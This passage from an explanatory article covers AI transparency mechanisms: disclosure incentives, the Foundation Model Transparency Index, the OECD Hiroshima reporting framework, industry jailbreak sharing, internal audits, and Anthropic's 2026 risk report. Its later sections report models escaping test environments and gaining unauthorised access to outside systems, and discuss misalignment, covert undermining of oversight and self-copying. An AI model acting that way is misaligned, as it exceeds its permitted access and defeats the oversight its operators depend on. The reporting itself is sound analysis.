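# Institutional mechanisms for AI transparency

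## What transparency about an AI system means, and for whom

Institutional mechanisms for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency are the standing arrangements of roles, duties and rights that determine who must record, share or check information about an AI system. Examples include a company's internal log of failures, the instructions a software vendor owes its customers, the reports that some laws require, independent audits, and the public lists of algorithms that some governments keep. These mechanisms matter because published facts about a model and computed explanations of its outputs often don't answer people's questions about the system.

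Transparency about an AI system can mean several things. Recital 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets out four in a definition quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*: systems should allow "appropriate traceability and explainability", people should know when they are dealing with AI, organisations using a system should learn what it can and cannot do, and the people it affects should learn their rights. A system could meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) conclude that transparency is "meaningful" when it gives particular people useful information that they can understand and act on.

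A workable definition of transparency is how far a person can get reliable answers to her legitimate questions about a system. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) turns this idea into a formal theory and traces legitimate questions to a person's rights, obligations and practical responsibilities. On this definition, calling a system "transparent" is incomplete without saying to whom, since a hiring tool, for example, can be transparent to the engineers who built it but opaque to everyone it ranks.

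### The parties and what they know

Take a tool that interviews job applicants by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list for the employer.

The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or system. EU law uses the word "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines to include a company that has somebody else build the system and then markets it under its own name. The developer of the hiring tool knows what data went into it, how it performed in testing and which faults have been found so far. After the sale, it may never learn which vacancies the employer uses the tool for, how seriously recruiters take the scores, or who gets the job. If it built the tool on another company's language model, it may not know everything about its own product either. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded playbook for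 managers, describes such borrowing as the usual situation for organisations adopting generative AI, and warns that the borrower inherits any gaps in the original company's disclosure.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work or services, here the employer. (Under the AI Act, someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer.) The employer knows its vacancies, its applicants and its final decisions, but usually has little idea how the tool arrives at a score. It is also the party a rejected candidate will write to, but, as *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out, an organisation cannot disclose information it has no access to.

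The regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules. For many purposes under the AI Act, this is a national "market surveillance authority". Regulators have considerable legal powers to demand information, but they first have to know that there is something to ask about. Because they don't see what happens inside companies day to day, they often find out only when someone files a report or complains.

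An auditor is an independent body that checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. It has expertise that the regulator or the employer may lack, but it can examine only the records and systems that a contract or law gives it access to.

Finally, there is the affected person, someone who does not control an AI system but is subject to decisions it helps make or bears its consequences. A job candidate, for example, knows what she wrote in a chat interview and that she did not get the job, but she may not know that software scored her answers. EU law gives people in her position some rights to information, but "affected person" is not among the 68 terms defined in Article 3 of the AI Act.

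### Four questions about one hiring tool

Each of these people wants to know something different about the tool:

- The candidate asks why the employer rejected her.
- The employer asks whether the tool suits its vacancies.
- The auditor asks whether the hiring process treats candidates alike.
- The regulator asks whether companies are reporting the tool's failures.

There are broadly two ways to try to answer them. One is technical disclosure, which means publishing information about the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), documentation and test scores. It also includes explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output or how it works inside. Researchers have developed many methods for computing explanations. Feature attribution, for example, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

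The other way is an institutional mechanism, such as a law that obliges the developer to tell the employer about known faults, or a contract that entitles the auditor to see past hiring decisions. Both arrangements require someone to keep the information and entitle someone else to ask for it, though neither reveals anything about the model on the day it comes into force.

Smith and Luka observe that regulators use "transparency" to mean sometimes disclosure, sometimes documentation and sometimes explainability. They also note that disclosure, often just a notice that AI is involved, is the least demanding of the three and the one that laws most commonly require. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) make a related distinction between information about models, data and procedures and "structural transparency", which concerns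 the organisational decisions behind a model, such as who should rate the example answers and what to do when the raters disagree. In the hiring tool, these decisions determine what counts as a good interview answer, and a reader could examine every weight in the model without learning who made those decisions or why.

If the developer publishes a complete and accurate description of its model, the employer gains the most. If the documentation states what the tool is for and how it performed on similar jobs, the employer has much of the answer it needs, and the AI Act's "instructions for use" are meant to provide this kind of information. The employer still has to try the tool on its own vacancies and applicants, because a tool that does well in general may do badly at picking night-shift nurses in a town where half the applicants write in a second language.

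The description also helps the candidate, but only if it comes with a record of her own case. An explanation might show that her answer about teamwork lowered her score. Whether she lost the job because of that depends on factors outside the model, such as where the employer set the cut-off, how strong the other applicants were, and whether a recruiter read her answers and disagreed with the score. The explanation covers most of what happened if the employer automatically rejects everyone below 60 points and she scored 55, but very little if a recruiter chose between five people with nearly equal scores.

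A description of the model can mislead an auditor. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool shortlists 40 of each, it is even-handed by that measure. But if recruiters then remove ten of the women because of gaps in their careers, 40 men and 30 women remain. Examining the model would not reveal this, and a published fairness score might lead people to think there was nothing to look for. Brännström and colleagues make the same point about a real recruitment tool at a municipality, where examining only the tool or only the employer's process would not show whether the recruitment had treated a candidate fairly.

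A description of an AI model does not help a regulator find out whether companies are reporting failures. For that, the regulator needs a rule about what counts as a failure, a duty to report, and some way to find cases that nobody reported. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify, but someone would have to notice it first, which is hard for rejected candidates because each sees only her own rejection.

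So a description of the model alone doesn't fully answer any of the four questions. It answers much of the employer's question, part of the candidate's in some cases, less of the auditor's than it may appear to, and none of the regulator's.

### Why seeing inside is not enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) make the best-known argument against expecting more disclosure to close the gap. They argue that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it, and that this knowledge allows people to hold the system to account. In their view, each of these steps can fail, and they describe ten limitations of the transparency ideal.

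People can see inside a system and still not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, Ananny and Crawford note, the engineers had total access to the system but could not say exactly where the problem arose. Systems also change, so someone who obtained the source code, training data and test data would have only a snapshot of an algorithm that might work differently after the next update. An organisation that has to open its records can also print them all, leaving the investigator to search hundreds of reams of paper for the page that matters.

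Others concern the step from knowing to holding someone to account. Exposure works by shaming an organisation or giving someone grounds to punish it, so it does little against one that is vulnerable to neither. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far resisted calls to open up. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, often with no one to discuss it with and no way to act on it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Transparent to whom?*, arguing that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

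Disclosure can also do harm by exposing people's private information. Companies often object that it would help users game their systems. For example, an applicant who knew which phrases raised her score would use them.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of inside it, meaning at the people, code, practices and norms that together produce its results. They accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but deny that access is sufficient. Their article is theoretical, and it gives examples of how transparency can fail without measuring how often it does. The point about engineers who cannot explain their own systems depends on the kind of model. If the hiring tool only added up points from a checklist, anyone could follow it. The second half of the argument would hold even then, because a candidate who understood the checklist would still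 need to complain to someone with the power to reopen the decision.

### How well current practice serves different people

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly people think current transparency practice serves them. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 400 people about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code): 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product team members) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. Twenty of the end-users later took part in a focus group.

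Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features from 1 to 5. Six were features a user might see while using a tool, such as source citations, plain-language explanations and confidence indicators. The other seven concerned governance, including training data information, public documentation, independent audits and recourse (a way to challenge or report a bad result). Respondents also said whether a tool they had used recently, or used regularly, offered each feature. To compare importance with availability, Smith and colleagues rescaled the importance ratings to a range of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available.

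Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. All three groups gave features similar importance, with averages between 82 and 84, but end-users were less likely to think the features were available. On average, 47% of end-users who gave a definite answer said that a feature was available, compared with 65% of builders and 60% of policymakers. The average gap between importance and availability was about 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers, and 17 for builders, or 19 for builders by a second calculation in the same paper.

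Of the gaps highlighted in the paper, the widest was for confidence indicators, at 55 points for end-users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. Training data information and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) were also among the largest gaps for every group. Public documentation showed a gap of 38 points for end-users, and the reason is fairly clear. Just 32% of them had heard of or used model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model, compared with 76% of builders. Most end-users have never come across this kind of documentation, even though much of it is public.

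Audits and recourse also fall short for end-users, by at least 20 points each, since that was end-users' smallest gap on any feature. For audits, though, the gap may be less informative than the number of people who could not answer. Across the whole sample, 121 of the 400 people did not know whether independent audits of their tool were available, the highest figure for any feature. For the features that users see on screen, the figure was between 10 and 35. Smith and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of the calculation, so the audit gap describes only the people who felt able to answer. Even a thorough audit does its intended audience little direct good if they cannot find it.

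When respondents had to pick the three most useful features for a specific task, few chose audits or recourse, so the gaps are not a ranking of what people most want. For a question about the location of the magnetic north pole, 6% picked audits and 8% recourse. Even end-users asking a chatbot about a long headache chose them no more often (4% and 8%). Builders choosing a model for a product picked them more often (13% and 16%). People seem more interested in oversight when choosing a system than when judging a single answer.

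The sample has clear limits. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the researchers found the policymakers largely through acquaintances and those acquaintances' contacts. Two-thirds of the sample lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 people lived in countries below the World Bank's upper-middle-income group. All respondents spoke English. The survey recorded what people believed was available, so a feature that exists but is hard to find would count as missing. That suits a study of people's experience, but it does not show what companies actually provide. Because the gap subtracts a percentage of yes-or-no answers from a rating of importance, comparing the gap between groups is safer than interpreting its exact size.

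The survey also has no group like the rejected candidate. Its end-users chose to use a chatbot and could at least look through its settings, while she never chose the hiring tool and may not know its name. She is probably worse off than they are, but the survey does not show by how much.

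## Voluntary disclosure, its incentives and common reporting formats

AI companies were publishing documents about their models long before any law required it. Economists have long asked whether companies will disclose enough voluntarily, and the classic answer is optimistic. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that a seller with good news will reveal it, so buyers will suspect the worst of a seller who stays quiet. If so, competition should lead sellers to disclose the facts about every product except the very worst, a process economists call unraveling.

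### How silence unravels

Suppose many developers each know the quality of their own model, and quality is spread evenly across models on a scale from 0 to 100. Buyers cannot observe quality directly, but they can check any figure a developer publishes, and they pay what they expect a model to be worth.

If models' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every developer stays silent, buyers value each model at the average, 50. A developer whose model is worth 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other developer whose model is worth more than 50. The remaining models are worth between 0 and 50, and buyers who understand this value them at 25. Developers with models worth between 25 and 50 then publish too, and the average value of the models still undisclosed falls to 12.5. This continues until only a developer whose model is worth zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

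In practice, publishing costs money, at least for the time of the people who run the tests and the lawyers who read the report. Suppose it costs 10, so a developer with a model of quality *t* ends up with *t* − 10 if it publishes. If everyone below *t* stays silent, buyers value the silent group at *t*/2. The borderline developer does equally well either way, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and buyers value them at 10. A developer at 15 would end up with only 5 if it published.

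If publishing costs 30, the same equation puts the borderline at 60. The borderline is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. Silence also becomes harder to interpret as the cost rises. At a cost of 30, a decent developer at 55 and a terrible one at 5 both stay silent, and buyers value both at 30.

### What else keeps companies quiet

The argument holds only if buyers can check what developers publish. If they can't, a developer at 10 can claim to be at 90. Buyers then have no reason to believe anyone who claims 90, so a developer that really is at 90 gains nothing by publishing. Independent audits are one way to make such claims checkable.

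Buyers also have to know that a developer has a result to disclose. Suppose developers learn their scores only by running a safety test, and half of them never run it. Buyers then can't tell a developer that is hiding a bad result from one that has no result. Even if publishing is free, developers that scored below about 41 will stay silent, because the untested models, which average 50, raise buyers' valuation of the whole silent group to about 41.

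A developer that explains how it selected its training data also helps its competitors and gets nothing from them in return. Much of the loss from publishing therefore comes from doing it alone. Suppose a developer loses 30 by publishing if its rivals keep their secrets and 10 if they publish the same facts. Every developer below 60 stays silent in an industry where secrecy is normal, but only those below 20 do where publishing is normal. No single developer can move the industry from secrecy to publishing, but a law requiring reports could, and perhaps so could an agreement on a common set of questions.

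Finally, not disclosing information counts against a company only if somebody notices. Most end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues did not know of model cards, and people who don't know that a document usually exists are unlikely to think less of a company for not publishing one.

### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some of the best evidence on what AI companies choose to reveal. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

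The team asked 23 companies to submit a report on their flagship model, and seven did. It then wrote reports for six more companies that it considered important, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, by searching public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then object or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

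A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if no one has confirmed it. It can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. This option matters most for companies that sell to other businesses. IBM and Writer, for example, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how those deployers use the models.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, averaging 15% on those indicators. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from test questions appearing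 in the training data.

#### How much of the fall is real

The drop from 58 to 41 partly reflects a harder test. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new ones, reworked 36 and left nine unchanged. A company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

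The set of companies changed too. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, only five or six points lower than before, going by the changes that Wan and colleagues list. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22, which lowered the overall figure.

Some companies' scores changed a great deal despite that modest average. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. Its flagship model had openly downloadable weights in the 2024 edition but not in 2025. Mistral also declined to write its own report in 2025, and the reports that the team wrote scored about half as high as those that companies wrote, partly because companies can reveal information that outsiders can't find.

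According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined did not see itself as an AI developer, and another was too busy.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed that the training data for one flagship model contained 1.2 trillion tokens (roughly, word fragments) but gave no figure for the next.

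*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the same 24 indicators to old and new models, so changes in the indicators do not affect its comparisons. The indicators come from the 2025 Index and concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Across 24 pairs of consecutive releases in the same model family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. A total score can rise even when information published for an earlier model is still missing. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2, for example, but neither came with the breakdown of named data sources that Meta had published for the first Llama.

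ChatGPT did the first round of coding for this study, and both authors then checked every entry. The sample covers only models with downloadable weights, so the results don't cover GPT or Claude. It also leaves out most models without a technical report, so a company can drop out of the comparison by no longer publishing one. This appears to be why the Llama series stops at 3.1. The study therefore probably understates the decline.

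#### Costs and customers

What companies disclose seems to depend largely on whether disclosure helps or harms them. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Good capability results attract customers, whereas a published risk may help someone sue. Companies facing copyright lawsuits also have a strong reason not to list their training data. By contrast, nine of the 13 named their computing provider, which does most of them little harm.

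Google explains the competitive risk most clearly. It told the Index team that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods and could also help attackers. Wan and colleagues also found that developers revealed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most, as one would expect if secrets become more valuable near the frontier. But a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same explanation, and outsiders have no way to tell which reason is the real one.

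A company's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data. IBM advertises its models on this basis. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure than Google, since IBM put the total cost of a model in its flagship family at about $10 million. Selling to businesses does not guarantee a high score, though, since Amazon does so too and scored 39.

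Five of the six large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. The sixth, Microsoft, declined to take part. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little reward for reaching the top. In the simple model, partial disclosure would make no sense because buyers would assume the worst about everything left out, but real buyers don't seem to be that suspicious.

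The Index measures disclosure, not model quality, so it can't show whether the companies that disclose less have worse models. It does show that competition had not forced every company to disclose by 2025. Because IBM met nearly all of the indicators while most companies left most of them unmet, much of the nondisclosure must have been a choice.

### A common questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is meant to get companies to answer the same questions at the same time. The process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor who follows the code. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting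 Framework* page.

A participating company answers a fixed questionnaire at least once a year. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists the seven sections of the questionnaire's first version, which include risk evaluation, information security, incident management and ways of marking AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

Asking every company the same question addresses two of the obstacles to unraveling. Readers know what information to expect, so they notice evasive answers. And a company that answers can at least hope that its rivals are answering too.

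The first round produced 25 reports, of which the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu and Salesforce (OECD, 2025). The OECD found that many participants were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Outside reviewers found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope, and hard to compare or verify, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks. The study points out that a company could submit a report on its risk management process without naming any risk it faces. It recommends asking companies to state which measure addresses which risk, and notes that suitable lists of measures already exist. For example, the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency,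 has 72 subcategories of practices.

Some of the benefit of reporting may come from preparing the answers. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions that participants found the exercise useful for internal coordination. That is plausible, since someone at the company has to find out who handles incidents before writing it down. But the companies are describing their own participation, and this benefit doesn't make the published answers more informative.

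#### Who checks the answers

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to attest that their submissions are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff confirm that each company is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers, including whether they are true.

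The OECD can remove a company from its public list for knowingly giving inaccurate information or for acting contrary to what it reported. Someone would have to discover this first, and the penalty is losing a listing that the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certification. In terms of the simple model, the framework gets developers to publish a number but gives buyers no way to check it.

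#### The second version

The OECD released version 2.0 in May 2026. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and it covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic, which took part in the first round, were not on the list, although they could still submit reports later. The OECD has since started a series of articles on the new submissions, beginning with *Inside AI risk management*.

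Mistral made this pledge but scored zero on the Index's 34 indicators about how companies build their models. A company reveals much less by describing how it manages risk than by describing its data, so even secretive companies would be expected to offer that kind of disclosure.

Supporters argue that a voluntary framework can improve over time. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* compares it to the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary standards everybody came to use. Voluntary rules are easier to revise than laws, and version 2.0 of the framework arrived only 15 months after the first. But the comparison leaves out that a computer must use the internet's protocols to connect to it, while an AI company can ignore the Hiroshima questionnaire and still sell its product.

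### Sharing among competitors

Some information is too dangerous to publish but still useful to other developers. If a company discovers a new jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, announcing it would help attackers. Telling only its competitors would help them fix their own models, but the company has little reason to do this unless they will do the same.

The Frontier Model Forum tries to arrange such exchanges. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that its six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum, the firms' experts and their lawyers had spent much of the previous year working out its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

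The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm. These capabilities include helping to develop chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and operating autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer.

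It is hard to know how much the agreement has changed, because the evidence comes from the Forum itself. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted that outsiders can't tell whether or how members would enforce the agreement, because its full text isn't public. The commenter still saw promise in private channels, because company lawyers might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other labs even when they wouldn't let them publish it.

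The incentives look better here than for public disclosure because each firm gets something in return, and with only six members, a firm that takes without giving should be fairly easy to spot. But xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, and a jailbreak that works on a member's model may well work on theirs. Customers, regulators and affected people don't see the information either, so the arrangement may make AI systems safer without making them more transparent to most people.

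Members can also brief governments voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says these briefings can be informal and ongoing, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. It also calls for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage them, which suggests companies still see some risk in being candid.

### When outsiders investigate

If companies won't reveal something and nobody requires them to, journalists and other commentators can try to find it out. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) uses game theory to model when commentators will make the effort. In the model, developers build safe or unsafe systems, regulators do or don't enforce the rules, commentators recommend for or against a system, and users either follow the recommendation or never adopt the technology.

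A commentator can investigate, which costs *c* and guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess and be wrong with probability *p*. A correct recommendation raises her reputation by *b*, and a wrong one lowers it by *w*. If users follow her advice, investigating earns her *b* − *c* and guessing earns her (1 − *p*)*b* − *pw* on average. Investigating is therefore better for her only when *c* is less than *p*(*b* + *w*).

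For example, suppose a correct recommendation gains a commentator 10 points of reputation, a wrong one loses her 20, and guesses are wrong 30% of the time. An investigation is then worth up to 9 points to her. If only half of users follow commentators, it is worth just 4.5, because her reputation changes only when people act on her advice. She still pays the same amount for the investigation, so if no users follow commentators, she won't investigate.

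When commentators investigate developers and users follow their recommendations, an unsafe developer sells nothing, so safety is profitable as long as it costs less than the sales are worth. If commentators make recommendations at random and regulators don't enforce the rules, safe and unsafe developers sell equally well, but the safe ones spend more. The paper concludes that the media can act as a kind of "soft" regulation, even where formal regulation does not exist, but that this depends on managing the costs and rewards of high-quality commentary.

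Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles, and these simulations also produced safe development under some conditions. Neither method uses data on real journalists or companies, so the work shows how the incentives interact but not how large they are. It also suggests another use for common reporting formats, because a journalist who can compare two companies' answers to the same question has less investigating to do, which lowers *c*.

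The most doubtful assumption is that an investigation always finds the truth. Someone without access to the company's records may have practically no way to find it. In 2025, a reporter could have read everything Mistral had published about its flagship model and still not learned what data it was trained on.

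## Records, reviews and reporting channels inside AI companies

Even with full access to a company, an investigator depends largely on what its employees recorded. If the maker of a hiring tool overwrites its test results with every update, an auditor or court cannot later use those records to establish how well the tool worked when it rejected a particular candidate. Any employees who remember the results may have left the company.

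In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had missed all three incidents when they happened, and found them later only because it had kept the transcripts.

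Outsiders still depended on Anthropic's account of what the transcripts contained. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic had reported a fourth incident by the end of September.

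### Deciding in advance what to record

A company can plan its records before it launches a product. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a group largely from Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development and ends before release. The auditors are employees, but they do not belong to the team that builds the system. Their work has five stages:

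| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use case, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is responsible for each part of the system and interview them | Stakeholder map, interview records, first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's documentation | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets describing the data |
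| Testing | Try to make the system fail and rank the risks | Test results, risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

For the hiring tool, the list of possible failures might include scoring applicants on fluent English instead of competence. To test for this, the auditors could submit the same answers twice, once in fluent English and once with mistakes typical of second-language writers. If the version with mistakes scored lower, the remediation plan would include a fix and the person responsible for it. The design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, holds all these documents so that a later reader can reconstruct who knew what before launch.

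Internal auditors can see code and training data that companies keep from outsiders as trade secrets, and they can find a problem before it harms anyone. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and management decides whether to launch. Raji and colleagues illustrated their framework for internal audits with hypothetical products, so their paper does not show how often such an audit would change a launch decision.

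### From a test result to a published claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page product of internal review. A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are. This one describes the situation as of July 15 and covers the dangers of models misusing their access inside an organisation, AI speeding up research more than society can cope with, and people using models to make chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover harms such as discrimination by a hiring tool.

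Anthropic builds its argument about the first danger from eight numbered claims. The underlying worry is misalignment, which roughly means that something in a model's processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the results of safety research. Anthropic breaks down the expected harm as follows:

*expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm left unprevented*

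To use invented numbers, if a problem has a 1% chance of occurring and would do 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 unit. Anthropic considers this calculation for three kinds of misalignment: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It mostly describes the factors with words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

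Claims 2 to 4 concern how likely or harmful each kind of misalignment is, and Claims 5 and 6 concern how much of the harm Anthropic would probably prevent. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic lists eight, including a model copying itself to outside computers. Claim 8 is that there is little risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

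Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. The claim starts from tests in which, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Anthropic infers that a seriously misaligned model would probably have shown signs of it by now. It acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

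Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, staff experts draft the assessment report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. They send their decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

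The board and the Trust therefore usually hear about the decision after the executives have made it. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic then publishes the claim with its evidence, its limitations and an overall rating. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" in August, up from "very low" in February, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Thezvi objects that Claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at "low", so the total could hardly be lower.

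The same report also gives a reason to doubt Claim 1. Anthropic disclosed that its training process had sometimes mistakenly rewarded models based partly on their written reasoning. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good but is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The test results alone would have given readers no reason to suspect this problem.

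### Reviewers and redactions

Anthropic tried out this kind of report in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review by two other colleagues and a review by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The internal reviewers could read every redacted passage, and Anthropic (2025) asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

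The August 2026 report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review is hardly independent, since the assessment covers Claude models, but it raised a substantive concern that a model might do well on alignment tests because its training had fitted it to them. METR also reviewed the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

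The Trust can also request an outside review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for this report. Otherwise, Anthropic's policy requires one only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The executives, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far.

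Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It promises to mark each redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but not how much it matters. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

Even a careful review can miss a mistake in the facts an argument relies on. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026 because a label marked the traffic as internal use. The failure affected roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic published its February report during this period. In the August chapter on weapons, it changed its February rating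 from "very low" to "low".

### Models that the public cannot use

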